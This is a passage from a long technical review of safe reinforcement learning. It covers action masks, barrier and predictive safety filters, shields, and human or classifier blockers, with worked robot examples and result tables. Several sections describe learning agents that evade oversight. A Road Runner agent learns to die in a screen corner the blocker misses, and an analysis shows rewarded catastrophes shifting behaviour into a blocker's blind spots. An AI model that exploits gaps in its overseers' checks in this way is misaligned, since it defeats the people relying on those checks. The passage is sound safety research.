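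The supporting theory has the same gap. Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted sum converges to the right values for the weights used in training, but they do not prove this for the individual estimates with a weight of 0, which are the ones that matter when somebody changes the weights later. All the estimates also assume that the agent keeps playing as it did in training, which is no longer true once it has stopped lying. The method applies only to learners that estimate action values, so it is unclear how to use it with PPO.

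### From invalid actions to harmful ones

The gradient for a masked action is zero whatever the reason for the mask. A network that trains with a mask therefore gets no direct information about a masked fall, just as it gets none about a masked order to an empty cell. It should also carry scores over from one state to another in a similar way, because this results from shared parameters. "Forward" could therefore become likely in states where it is dangerous, just as "descend" can in states where it is invalid.

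On the smallest map in the 2020 experiment, the agents kept 84% of their return after the mask was removed, although about a third of their orders went to cells without a valid unit. If each of these orders had been a fall, an agent would have had about a 2% chance of getting through its first ten steps. A high return after mask removal is therefore evidence of safety only if mistakes do as much harm in the experiment as they would in use.

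Further training without the mask also has opposite effects on invalid actions and harmful shortcuts. An invalid action earns nothing, so the gradient gradually reduces its probability. This is the first condition of the suppression theorem, and a harmful shortcut that earns more than the permitted route violates it. When the delivery robot first goes over the edge, it receives a return of 5.9 instead of 3.5, and the gradient makes the fall more likely.

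These experiments cover this second case poorly. Most masks in Huang and Ontañón's game and in Craftax forbid actions that achieve nothing. The Craftax mask also forbids walking into lava, but the published returns don't separate deaths in lava from other failures. Lava in Pranger and Könighofer's environment is dangerous, but entering it lowers the agent's reward, so the reward function already discourages what the mask forbids. Lying in Coup does increase reward, but the agent was free to lie during training. A direct test would be to train an agent with a mask that forbids a harmful but rewarded action, remove the mask, and count how often the agent takes the action, immediately and after further training.

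## Experiments with filters that correct continuous actions

Most safety filters on robots project continuous actions, such as speeds or rotor thrusts. Researchers have run part of the direct test for these filters that is missing for masks. In one drone study, the reward favoured a flight path slightly beyond the limits the filter enforced, so some forbidden actions earned reward. The researchers then removed the filter in simulation and counted the violations.

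### How a filter finds the smallest correction

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive where the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the delivery robot near the stairwell, h can be the distance to the edge in metres. If the robot drives towards the edge at v metres per second, h falls by v metres every second. The filter then requires

v ≤ α · h

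where α is a constant that the designer chooses. With α = 0.5, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, at 0.3 from 0.6 metres, and at 0.05 from 10 centimetres. If it proposes 1 metre per second at a distance of 0.6 metres, the nearest permitted speed is 0.3, so the smallest correction is 0.7. A proposal of 0.2 passes unchanged. A robot that always drives at the limit halves its distance to the edge about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches it.

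When the robot can move in several directions, the condition becomes ∇h · v ≥ −αh, where ∇h is the direction in which safety increases fastest. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compute the correction with a single formula. Writing a for ∇h and b for −αh, they set

v_safe = v + (b − a · v) · a / |a|²

whenever a · v is less than b. Suppose the robot, again 0.6 metres from the edge, proposes to move towards it at 1 metre per second and along it at 0.5. Then a is (−1, 0) and b is −0.3, and the formula turns (1, 0.5) into (0.3, 0.5). The robot slows its approach but moves along the edge as fast as before.

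The barrier condition assumes a controller that reacts continuously, but a digital controller holds each action for a short time Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps, h is at least (1 − αΔt)ᵏ times its starting value, minus an error that vanishes as Δt shrinks. With α = 0.5 and Δt = 0.1 seconds, the robot keeps at least 95% of its distance at each step, apart from this error. The error is zero for a straight edge, but near a curved obstacle the robot may end up slightly over the limit.

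The formula also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, which a heavy robot can't. Krasowski and colleagues add that a suitable h is hard to find, especially when obstacles move. A model predictive safety filter searches for a plan instead:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the robot to look for a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, starting as close as possible to the proposal.
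3. Every predicted state must respect the limits, even under the worst disturbance the designer allows for.
4. The last state must lie in a terminal set, where a simple backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
5. The robot executes only the first action, and the filter repeats the search at the next step.

If the search finds no plan, the robot continues with the rest of its last valid one.

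Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.5 metres to stop, and standing still is its terminal set. With steps of 0.1 seconds and no disturbances, the filter allows one more step at full speed when the robot is 0.6 metres from the edge, since 0.5 metres will remain. At 0.5 metres, the robot has to brake as hard as it can. The search must look at least eleven steps ahead to find the plan that begins at 0.6 metres. A barrier filter with α = 0.5 would start slowing this robot at 2 metres.

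Late intervention leaves the policy more freedom but makes the corrections harsher. According to *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), a cautious filter reduces a competent policy's performance by intervening too often, while a permissive one lets an unreliable policy reach the boundary, where sudden corrections are harmful. The paper proposes adjusting the filter's caution to an estimate of the policy's reliability on the current input.

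### Filters added only at deployment

A policy trained without a filter has not learned to slow down near the limit. It pushes against the limit, the filter pushes it back, and once there is room, the filter lets the next push through. Control engineers call this oscillation "chattering". It wastes energy, makes the motion jerky and can keep the robot from completing its task.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measure how quickly the inputs change. They divide the change in each input between consecutive steps by the step length, square the results, add them up and take the square root. An input that stays at 0.3 scores 0. If it alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 for five steps of 0.1 seconds, each of the four changes contributes (0.4/0.1)² = 16, and the score is √64 = 8.

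A controller trained with PPO had to fly a simulated quadrotor drone along a figure-eight for 5 seconds, making 50 decisions per second. Each step earned exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from the reference position in metres, so perfect tracking would give a return of 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the extent of the figure-eight, so a drone on the reference path would break them.

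The controller trained with no filter and no penalties scored 222.1 without a filter and 200.2 when a predictive filter corrected its actions. Some loss was unavoidable because the filter blocks the outermost parts of the path. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 with the filter active, so about 14 of the 22 lost points came from the mismatch between controller and filter. The mismatched controller also had more than twice the chattering score, 16.4 compared with 7.5.

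*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* shows a more serious failure in small grid worlds, where the actions are discrete. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and trains on experience simulated with that model. For the paper, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux trained an agent on an open map and then put obstacles across its route. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. A simple shield that replaced each unsafe action with a stop prevented the collision but left the agent stuck in front of the obstacle.

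Their own shield checks whether the policy's plan is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the shield copies the value table for the nearby states, trains the copy in the model with the safety check on, and acts on the updated copy. The agent stayed in a loop with N = 0 but found the new shortest route with N = 1. Averaged over six starting cells, it needed 6% more steps than the optimum with N = 1 and 5% more with N = 2. Each step took 1.2 seconds to compute with N = 1 and 1.8 seconds with N = 2.

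In a second map, a gate stayed closed until the third time step. The simple shield did best because the agent waited at the gate until it opened, while the predictive shield needed 5% to 6% more steps than the optimum. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, a detour would have been faster. The predictive shield never changes the original value table, so the agent would collide with the new obstacles again if the shield were removed.

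The smallest correction isn't always the best. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), the filter stops a robot from carrying its load into a dangerous position near two battery terminals. Moving the load away from the hazard preserved much more task success than holding it still. Minimal corrections can keep the load close to the limit, and they left considerably more hazard than either alternative, with no measurable gain in task success. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, projecting a few unsafe proposals in a row onto the boundary quickly left the robot with very few safe actions. They suggest aiming the correction at a point some way inside the safe set.

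A filter added at deployment can also improve performance. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) shield policies that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their earlier attempts, without changing their network parameters. Each task has a budget for safety costs. The shield predicts the future cost of several candidate actions and makes those predicted to exceed the budget less likely to be chosen. If an action is predicted to exceed the budget by 2 units, the shield multiplies its weight by e⁻², or about 0.14.

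With a simulated four-legged robot, the return rose from 247.8 to 324.4 and the average cost per episode fell from 1.34 to 0.34. With a simulated two-legged runner, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but so did the return, from 252.8 to 154.3. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too restrictive with the runner because its predictions were least accurate for that robot. The gains may not come from the shield alone, since its predictive model and the policy share part of a network and are trained together. The shield also gives no guarantee, because it can still choose an action that exceeds the budget.

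### Filters in both training and deployment

If the filter is going to stay, the obvious remedy for chattering is to let the policy train behind it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to training:

- The filter corrects every action during training, and PPO records the proposed action.
- Each correction reduces the reward by α times the squared size of the correction. (This α is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the constant in the barrier condition.)
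- Episodes start only from safe states. The program draws a random starting state, asks the filter whether a safe plan exists, and draws again if there is none.

They compared these policies with ordinary PPO, with and without a fixed penalty for each violation of the limits. They trained five times in each setting and tested the resulting policies from 100 starting states.

| | No filter in training, no penalty | No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | All three changes, α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
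|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with filter | 200.2 | 210.3 | 212.6 | 214.1 | 210.7 | 202.4 |
| Return without filter | 222.1 | 222.2 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 | 202.3 |
| Chattering score with filter | 16.4 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The clearest benefit is safety during training. The few violations that still occurred during training happened because the researchers softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. No policy violated the limits in tests with the filter on. The gain in return is less impressive, since the best policy earned 7% more than the controller trained with no filter and no penalty, but only 2% more than the one trained with a well-chosen violation penalty. Returns also varied by about 14 points across runs and starting states.

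Training with the filter also required less experience. The fastest policy trained without a filter took 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the fastest policy trained with one. However, each step with the filter took about five times as long to compute, so training took longer in wall-clock time. In a slower, more realistic simulator, the filter added little to the time per step.

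The researchers then flew a real Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, twice around a figure-eight in 15 seconds. They flew each policy five times, and the maximum return was 375.

| | No filter in training, no penalty | No filter, violation penalty 1 | All three changes, α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with filter | 263.5 | 311.7 | 316.1 | 305.5 |
| Chattering score | 237.3 | 143.8 | 199.9 | 154.0 |
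| Training steps with a violation | 47.7% | 14.3% | 6.3% | 2.7% |

Taking the filter into account mattered more on the real drone, where it raised the return by 20%. But the simple violation penalty achieved nearly all of this gain and produced the smoothest flight. The policy with the highest return had a 39% higher chattering score than the violation-penalty policy. The main reason to filter during training is therefore to avoid crashes, which matters most when the drone trains in the real world.

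Oh and colleagues, who proved that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, also tested this in experiments. On two tasks, policies trained behind permissive filters matched or exceeded both ordinary SAC and CPO, a method that limits safety costs when it updates the policy. Ordinary SAC also learned to avoid violations, but only after committing many.

The improvement likely occurs because the corrections are part of the environment in which the policy learns. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes this as learning to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that don't trigger needless overrides. A policy could also learn to exploit gaps in a faulty filter, so a drop in corrections alone doesn't show that the policy has become safer.

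### Filters removed after training

When the filter was removed in the drone experiment, the return of the policy with α = 1, which had been the highest with the filter, fell from 214.1 to 31.2. With α = 10, the average return was 210.7 both with and without the filter. Every policy violated the limits without the filter, though policies trained with larger penalties did so less often. The return is a poor measure of safety here because the drone can earn reward by following the reference path beyond the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even if the policy was trained with penalties.

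Yang and colleagues wanted to make the filter unnecessary at deployment. They are mainly interested in humanoid robots, which have limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of their own position. They first compared training methods in a simple simulation where a round agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The barrier function is the agent's distance to the nearest obstacle or wall.

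The four policies trained with PPO in different ways. The first used neither a filter nor a safety reward, the second only a safety reward, the third only a filter, and the fourth both. The safety reward has two parts:

r = min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|² / σ²) − 1

The first part is the amount by which the proposal v breaks the barrier condition, and the second grows with the size of the correction. Both are zero for a safe proposal. If the delivery robot proposes 1 metre per second where 0.3 is safe, and σ is 0.5 as in the simulation, the first part is −0.7 and the second about −0.86. The program multiplies the sum by 100, so this proposal would reduce the reward by 156 points, while progress towards the goal adds at most 20 points per step.

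The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments. The failures were collisions.

| Training | With filter at deployment | Without filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy that had trained with only a filter did worse than the policy that had trained with no safety measures. The unprotected policy had lost reward for collisions during training. For the filtered policy, driving at an obstacle probably had little consequence, because the filter only reduced its speed towards the obstacle and let it slide along the side.

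Most of the safety that remained after the filter was removed seems to come from the safety reward. When deployed without a filter, agents trained with the safety reward alone succeeded 91.9% of the time, and agents trained with both the reward and the filter succeeded 92.7%. With 1,000 test environments, chance alone could explain this difference. The gap was larger when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, with 91.7% success for the combination and 87.6% for the reward alone. The choice of test environments is unlikely to explain this larger gap, but variation between training runs could. With the filter, agents clearly learned faster and without accidents.

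Even the best policy had a failure rate of 7.3% without its filter, compared with 1.0% with it. A 7.3% failure rate may be acceptable for a small robot in an open hall, but it is far too high for a robot at a stairwell.

The same method let a Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a runtime filter. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. The approach can therefore work on hardware, but Yang and colleagues report no success rates for these trials. For the stairs, they also changed other parts of the reward, such as the term for how high the robot lifts its feet, so the filter and the safety reward may not explain the whole improvement.

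The policies in both the drone and navigation studies trained behind a filter with a penalty for corrections, yet the drone policy with α = 1 collapsed when it lost its filter. The shape of the penalty may explain this. The drone's penalty grows with the square of the correction, so when α is 1, a correction of 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.01, compared with a maximum reward of 1 per step. With α = 10, the same correction gives a penalty of 0.1. The navigation penalty has a large weight and includes a term proportional to the violation, so even small violations bring a substantial penalty.

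### What to record for learning

The theory shows that the recorded action can determine whether a learner adapts to a block. To see which record works best in practice, Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hover a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor. They used five versions of common algorithms, with ten runs each, and compared projection with replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions. The table summarises the quadrotor results, averaged over the algorithms.

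| What the learner records | With projection | With random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | clearly worse than with replacement | good |
| Proposed action with a penalty | best | best |
| Executed action | some benefit | worse performance |
| Executed action, and proposed action with a penalty | some benefit | worse performance |

Recording the proposed action with a penalty also led to the fewest corrections, and agents trained this way outperformed, on average, agents trained without a safety mechanism. Recording the executed action hurt most with PPO, an on-policy method. It did more harm with replacement than with projection, probably because a random safe action can be far from anything the policy would have chosen, whereas projection stays close to the proposed action.

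*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) explains why recording only the proposed action works so poorly with projection. Near the stairwell, every proposal above 0.3 metres per second earns the same reward as 0.3, so the agent gets no signal that 0.4 is nearly right. The paper calls this action aliasing. Random replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for an arbitrary safe action, which is often worse than a safe action the agent would have chosen well, so the agent has a reason to stop making unsafe proposals even without a penalty.

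Some researchers build the projection into the policy network as its last layer, so that learning can account for the correction. This only partly solves the problem, because the filter still removes part of the gradient. When it turns (1, 0.5) into (0.3, 0.5), small changes in the policy's speed along the edge affect the executed action, but small changes in its speed towards the edge don't. The gradient is therefore zero in the direction that matters for safety. A penalty on the size of the correction can restore it.

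Krasowski and colleagues also tried a continuous version of masking, which scales the full range of actions down to the safe range. If the robot can drive at up to 1 metre per second in either direction, and the filter permits at most 0.3, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.3 and a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.15. Different proposals therefore still lead to different actions. But the method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it also limits the robot to 0.3 when backing away from the edge, even though the robot could safely do so at full speed. The method worked well for the pendulum and gave mixed results for the quadrotor.

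The benchmark does not show which record is best for harder tasks, because in both of its tasks the most rewarding state lies well inside the safe set. A penalty for unsafe proposals therefore pushes the policy towards what it should be doing anyway. The drone's figure-eight is harder because the drone can earn more reward by going beyond the limits.

### When penalties teach safety and when they teach excessive caution

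With a reliable filter, an unsafe proposal gains the agent nothing, because the filter corrects it to a safe action that the agent could have proposed itself. Even a small penalty for unsafe proposals then makes the safe proposal the better choice. Without a filter, the penalty has to exceed the extra return from the unsafe action. For example, if going over the edge raises the robot's return by 2.4 and the penalty is 1, the robot will still go over.

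This suggests that a small penalty should be enough when a filter is present during training. A larger one can hurt performance on the task, because policies choose actions partly at random while they learn. Suppose the safe limit is 0.3 and the policy's proposals vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average is exactly 0.3, half the proposals exceed the limit, and the mean squared correction is 0.1² / 2 = 0.005. At α = 1, the penalty averages 0.005 per step, which hardly matters if a step can earn a reward of 1. At α = 100, it averages 0.5, so the policy does better to keep well away from the limit and give up some of the task.

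The drone results fit this account. Raising α from 1 to 100 lowered the return with the filter from 214.1 to 202.4 and the chattering score from 7.5 to 3.0. The drone flew more smoothly but followed the path less closely. A moderate value of 10 lowered the return only slightly and made the policy much less dependent on the filter.

A penalty also teaches the robot the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly treats everything within ten metres of the stairwell as unsafe, a penalised robot learns to avoid the whole area, including the lift, and may keep avoiding it after the filter is fixed or removed. A robot trained with the filter but no penalty loses access to the area only while the filter is on.

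The form of the penalty also matters. A fixed deduction for every correction is the same whether the agent proposes 0.4 or 5 metres per second, so the agent can learn from it that it made a mistake but not how to reduce the mistake. A fixed deduction was enough to improve training in the simple tasks of Krasowski and colleagues, but they caution that other tasks may need more careful tuning and that agents might exploit the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction.

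### Results by timing

| Filter present | Performance | Safety in training | Safety without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment only | Often lower: the drone's return fell from 222.1 to 200.2, and a simple shield left the grid-world agent stuck | None from the filter: 82.8% of the drone's training steps violated the limits | As after ordinary training: the drone violated its limits and the grid-world agent collided |
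| In training and at deployment | High: up to 214.1 for the drone, and 98.8% to 99.0% success in navigation | High: about 0.2% of the drone's training steps violated the softened limits | Not needed while the filter stays on |
| In training only, no penalty or safety reward | Poor: 38.7% success in navigation | High | Poor: more collisions than after training with no safety measures |
| In training only, with a penalty or safety reward | High if the penalty is strong enough: 92.7% success in navigation, and a drone return of 210.7 with α = 10 but 31.2 with α = 1 | High | Better but not assured: 7.3% of navigation runs ended in a collision, and the drone still violated its limits |

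## Experiments in which a human or a trained classifier does the blocking

A formally computed shield needs a written definition of danger and a model of how the agent could reach it. For many tasks nobody can supply either, though a person watching the agent would recognise most dangers in time. That person can block the dangerous actions, or a program can learn from the person's decisions which actions to block.

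### Pruning actions on a human's judgement

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues place a program between the agent and its environment. The program can consult a human about every action, and it doesn't access the learner's internals, so it works with any algorithm. When the human rejects an action, the program sends nothing to the environment. The agent stays in the same state and gets a large negative reward, with no indication of whether the human or the environment caused this.

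They claim that such a protocol can preserve the optimal policy even if the human knows the task only roughly. Suppose the human can estimate the value of every action with an error of at most β. The protocol permits action a in state s if

Q_H(s, a) ≥ max over a′ of Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

where Q_H is the human's estimate. At worst, the estimate is β too low for the best action and β too high for a rival, so the best action never falls more than 2β behind and always passes. By similar reasoning, every permitted action is at most 4β worse than the best one.

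Abel and colleagues prove that an agent loses at most 4β if it makes a single mistake and then behaves perfectly. They conclude that the agent's policy is never more than 4β below the optimum, but an agent that loses 4β at every step can lose 4β / (1 − γ) in total, which is 40β if the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The result also depends on what the human is estimating. The delivery robot earns a return of 5.9 by going over the edge and 3.5 by using the lift. A human who estimated these returns to within 0.5 would permit the fall and prune the lift. The protocol prevents accidents only if the human judges actions by their real consequences. In that case, it preserves the policy that is best by the human's standards, which may not be best by the agent's reward.

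The main test used a program in place of a human. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, the program blocked every action that would have pushed the paddle over a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an agent without this protection performed almost as well as the protected agent, but its total return over the training period was about five times worse. The test shows what blocking can achieve when it catches every dangerous action, which is easy to do when the danger is exceeding a speed limit.

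### Human blocking in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used real human overseers, and trained a classifier to take over from them. The experiment had three stages:

1. A new agent started playing an Atari game, slowed down so that a human could follow. For 4.5 hours, the human watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. Each blocked attempt brought the agent a penalty.
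2. The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. They set the threshold for blocking low, to avoid missing any catastrophe.
3. The blocker took over permanently, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Losing a life in a video game harms nobody, so the researchers designated certain outcomes as catastrophes. They chose only locally avoidable outcomes, which a change of course at the last moment can still prevent.

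| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with human and blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocker reduced deaths in Road Runner by a factor of 50, to a rate of 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

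For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the forbidden action. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded the highest return available, so an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. Such a large penalty was impossible in Space Invaders, where the learner reduced all rewards to +1 or −1. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

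Blocking did not seem to impair learning. The blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones and reached higher scores. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports the opposite for a system that switches abruptly to a safe controller, where the learner's value estimates gradually diverged. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps in the data between the learner's actions and the controller's. The frequency of interruptions may explain the difference. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so few blocked steps entered its data.

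### Why the Pong agent kept trying

Saunders and colleagues counted how often the trained Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move, which indicates how many catastrophes it would have caused without the blocker. They varied whether the agent sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one, and whether it was still learning.

| Choice of action | Still learning | Attempts per episode |
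|---|---|---|
| Random | yes | 0.012 |
| Most probable | yes | 0.079 |
| Random | no | 0.003 |
| Most probable | no | 0 |

Making the agent always take its most probable action increased its attempts at the forbidden action, so random choice was not the main cause. Only switching off learning brought the rate down. The researchers therefore attribute the attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned about one situation while training on others. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer gets training examples that teach it to do so. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave the forbidden action varied between 0.000000001 and 0.3.

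A learning agent that lost its blocker at this point could be expected to cause a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. Stopping its training first would help, but how much would depend on when training stopped, because the policy is much safer at some moments than at others.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. One of them had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped all its attempts, and the agent still learned to play well. This is a better test of whether the blocker can stop an agent that starts out trying to enter the zone than of whether an agent can find the blocker's weaknesses, because the agent seems to have been rewarded for entering the zone only in its earlier training. The zone is also easy to recognise, since it is always in the same part of the screen.

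### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while a coyote chases them. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more than it would on the unfamiliar Level 2. Reinforcement learning agents often learn to do this on purpose, so they earn reward for dying, the forbidden outcome.

An early version of the blocker kept the death rate low for most of training, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because this position looks different from the others. Agents had found different weaknesses in an even earlier version.

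The researchers then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Careless labelling had therefore caused many of the deaths, but the retrained blocker still did not prevent all of them.

### Why a learner is harder to block than a test dataset

Engineers normally test a classifier on held-out data, examples kept back from training. These data do not change in response to the classifier's performance, but a learning agent's behaviour does. The agent receives a penalty when the blocker catches an attempt but keeps any reward from the catastrophe when the blocker misses one, so training makes the missed kind of attempt more common. Theory predicts this incentive to avoid blocks for learners whose objective includes the block.

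Suppose a blocker recognises every attempt by the delivery robot to drive over the edge, except when the robot comes from the dim side corridor. At first, one attempt in 1,000 comes from there, so the blocker catches 99.9% of attempts in held-out data. Now let the robot make 100 attempts in each round of training, and suppose that each round doubles the ratio of corridor attempts to all other attempts. After n rounds, the share of attempts that the blocker misses is

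m(n) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 999)

| Rounds completed | Expected falls in the next 100 attempts, fixed miss rate | Expected falls in the next 100 attempts, shifting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50.6 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 97.0 |

Over the first 16 rounds, a fixed miss rate leads to 1.6 falls, while the shifting one leads to about 556. The blocker is the same in both cases and would still score 99.9% on the original data. The doubling is an arbitrary assumption, but a slower shift would only delay the rise.

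The rise depends on the catastrophe being rewarding. In Road Runner, the death rate also jumped several times before the agent found its exploit, but the agent scored less during those jumps and didn't keep up the behaviour. An agent can therefore stumble on a blocker's mistakes without any incentive, because its behaviour changes as it learns, but the incentive makes it return to them.

A classifier can also do badly on a policy that has stopped learning. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains policies on a fixed dataset, together with a hazard critic, a network that classifies actions as safe or unsafe. When tested on the actions the policies executed, the critic classified a non-negligible fraction of the unsafe ones as safe. The policy's later actions may account for some of these errors, because the test counts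 an action as unsafe if a violation follows it.

### Classifier errors and gaps in the definition

The death in the top corner was a classifier error. The human overseers would have blocked the action that led to it, but the classifier didn't. More or better training examples can correct such errors.

A blocker that copies the human perfectly will still allow any harm that the human's definition leaves out. Saunders and colleagues describe the forbidden outcome in Road Runner in two ways, as losing a life on Level 1 and as touching the coyote. The coyote is the main cause of death on that level but not the only one, so a perfect blocker for the second definition would permit deaths from other causes. Similarly, if an attendant stops the delivery robot only from driving over the edge, the robot might learn to throw parcels down the stairwell. A blocker trained on the attendant's decisions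 would allow this, and more training on the same decisions would not help, so someone would have to notice the problem and change the rule.

One way to tell the two apart is to show the overseer the case and ask whether the existing rule forbids it. Wrong labels, like those in the Road Runner data, fall in between, because the rule was right but the human misapplied it and the blocker learned the mistake.

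*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how incompletely a set of blocks can describe a task. The agents receive no reward for the task, only −1 whenever a supervisor triggers an emergency stop. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never broke the supervisor's rule but also never landed.

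They prove that the policies with the fewest interventions form a set whose size depends on how much the interventions reveal. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. If the supervisor forbids one bad action in one state, many policies remain, including useless ones. To choose among them, the researchers penalise the agent for departing from the policy it had before. At each step, the agent receives

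−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀)

where φ is the probability of an intervention, D measures how much the new policy π differs from the earlier policy π₀ in that state, and ω sets the weight of this difference. With this penalty the lander learned to land. The method consistently did better than intervention avoidance alone, especially when interventions revealed little and the earlier policy was good. It made no real difference when the earlier policy had itself learned only from interventions.

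The supervisors in these experiments were programs, so the results don't show how people would intervene. An agent with an ordinary task reward would have a reason to land, so the result matters most where blocks are the main source of feedback. A human who takes over the controls gives the agent more information than one who only stops it, because the agent can learn what to do as well as what to avoid. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), the learner assigns positive values to the human's actions and negative values to the actions the human interrupted.

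### The cost of human attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a human has to spend as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The total was this low because a new agent attempts the forbidden move often. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the move, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples at that stage would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days. Training a blocker therefore takes longer when the agent is safer, but the blocker is still needed because the agent forgets to avoid the move.

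Dangers that appear late also take a lot of human time to oversee. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. The researchers estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. At the Pong overseer's pace, it would take about two and a half years without a break. They conclude that their implementation would not scale even to other Atari games, and suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early on, or calling the human only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. The program that decides when to call the human must not miss any new danger, so building it poses much the same problem as building the blocker.

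Newer robot experiments also rely on human attention. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes installers who intervene often early in training and less as the robot improves. This saves less work than the drop in interventions suggests, because the installer still has to watch the robot. The evaluation switches interventions off, which directly tests whether the robot can manage without them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of the human's work to a second learning agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a human as backup.

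### Retraining the blocker on new data

One response to shifts in the agent's behaviour is to keep updating the blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest several periods of human oversight, each providing new training data. But unless a human is watching when the agent finds a new weakness in the blocker, the data needed to correct it come from an accident. In the dim corridor example, the first fall could be enough to correct the blocker if someone investigated it immediately. After ten rounds without an investigation, about half of all attempts would end in a fall.

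A blocker that is updated on new data may also lose its ability to recognise dangerous events, because these become rare as the policy improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) keeps old failures in a separate memory and draws a fixed share of every training batch from it. If one state in 10,000 leads to a fall, a random batch of 1,000 states contains 0.1 such states on average, but a batch with a fixed share of one half contains 500.

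In the experiments of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where a program re-estimates the shield's model during training, no single update interval worked best in every environment. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced unsafe episodes near the gravity well from 8.2% to 0%, but it also lowered the average reward from 12.9 to −2.3. In the aircraft environment, the more frequent updates raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9%.

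### Blocking in cases of doubt

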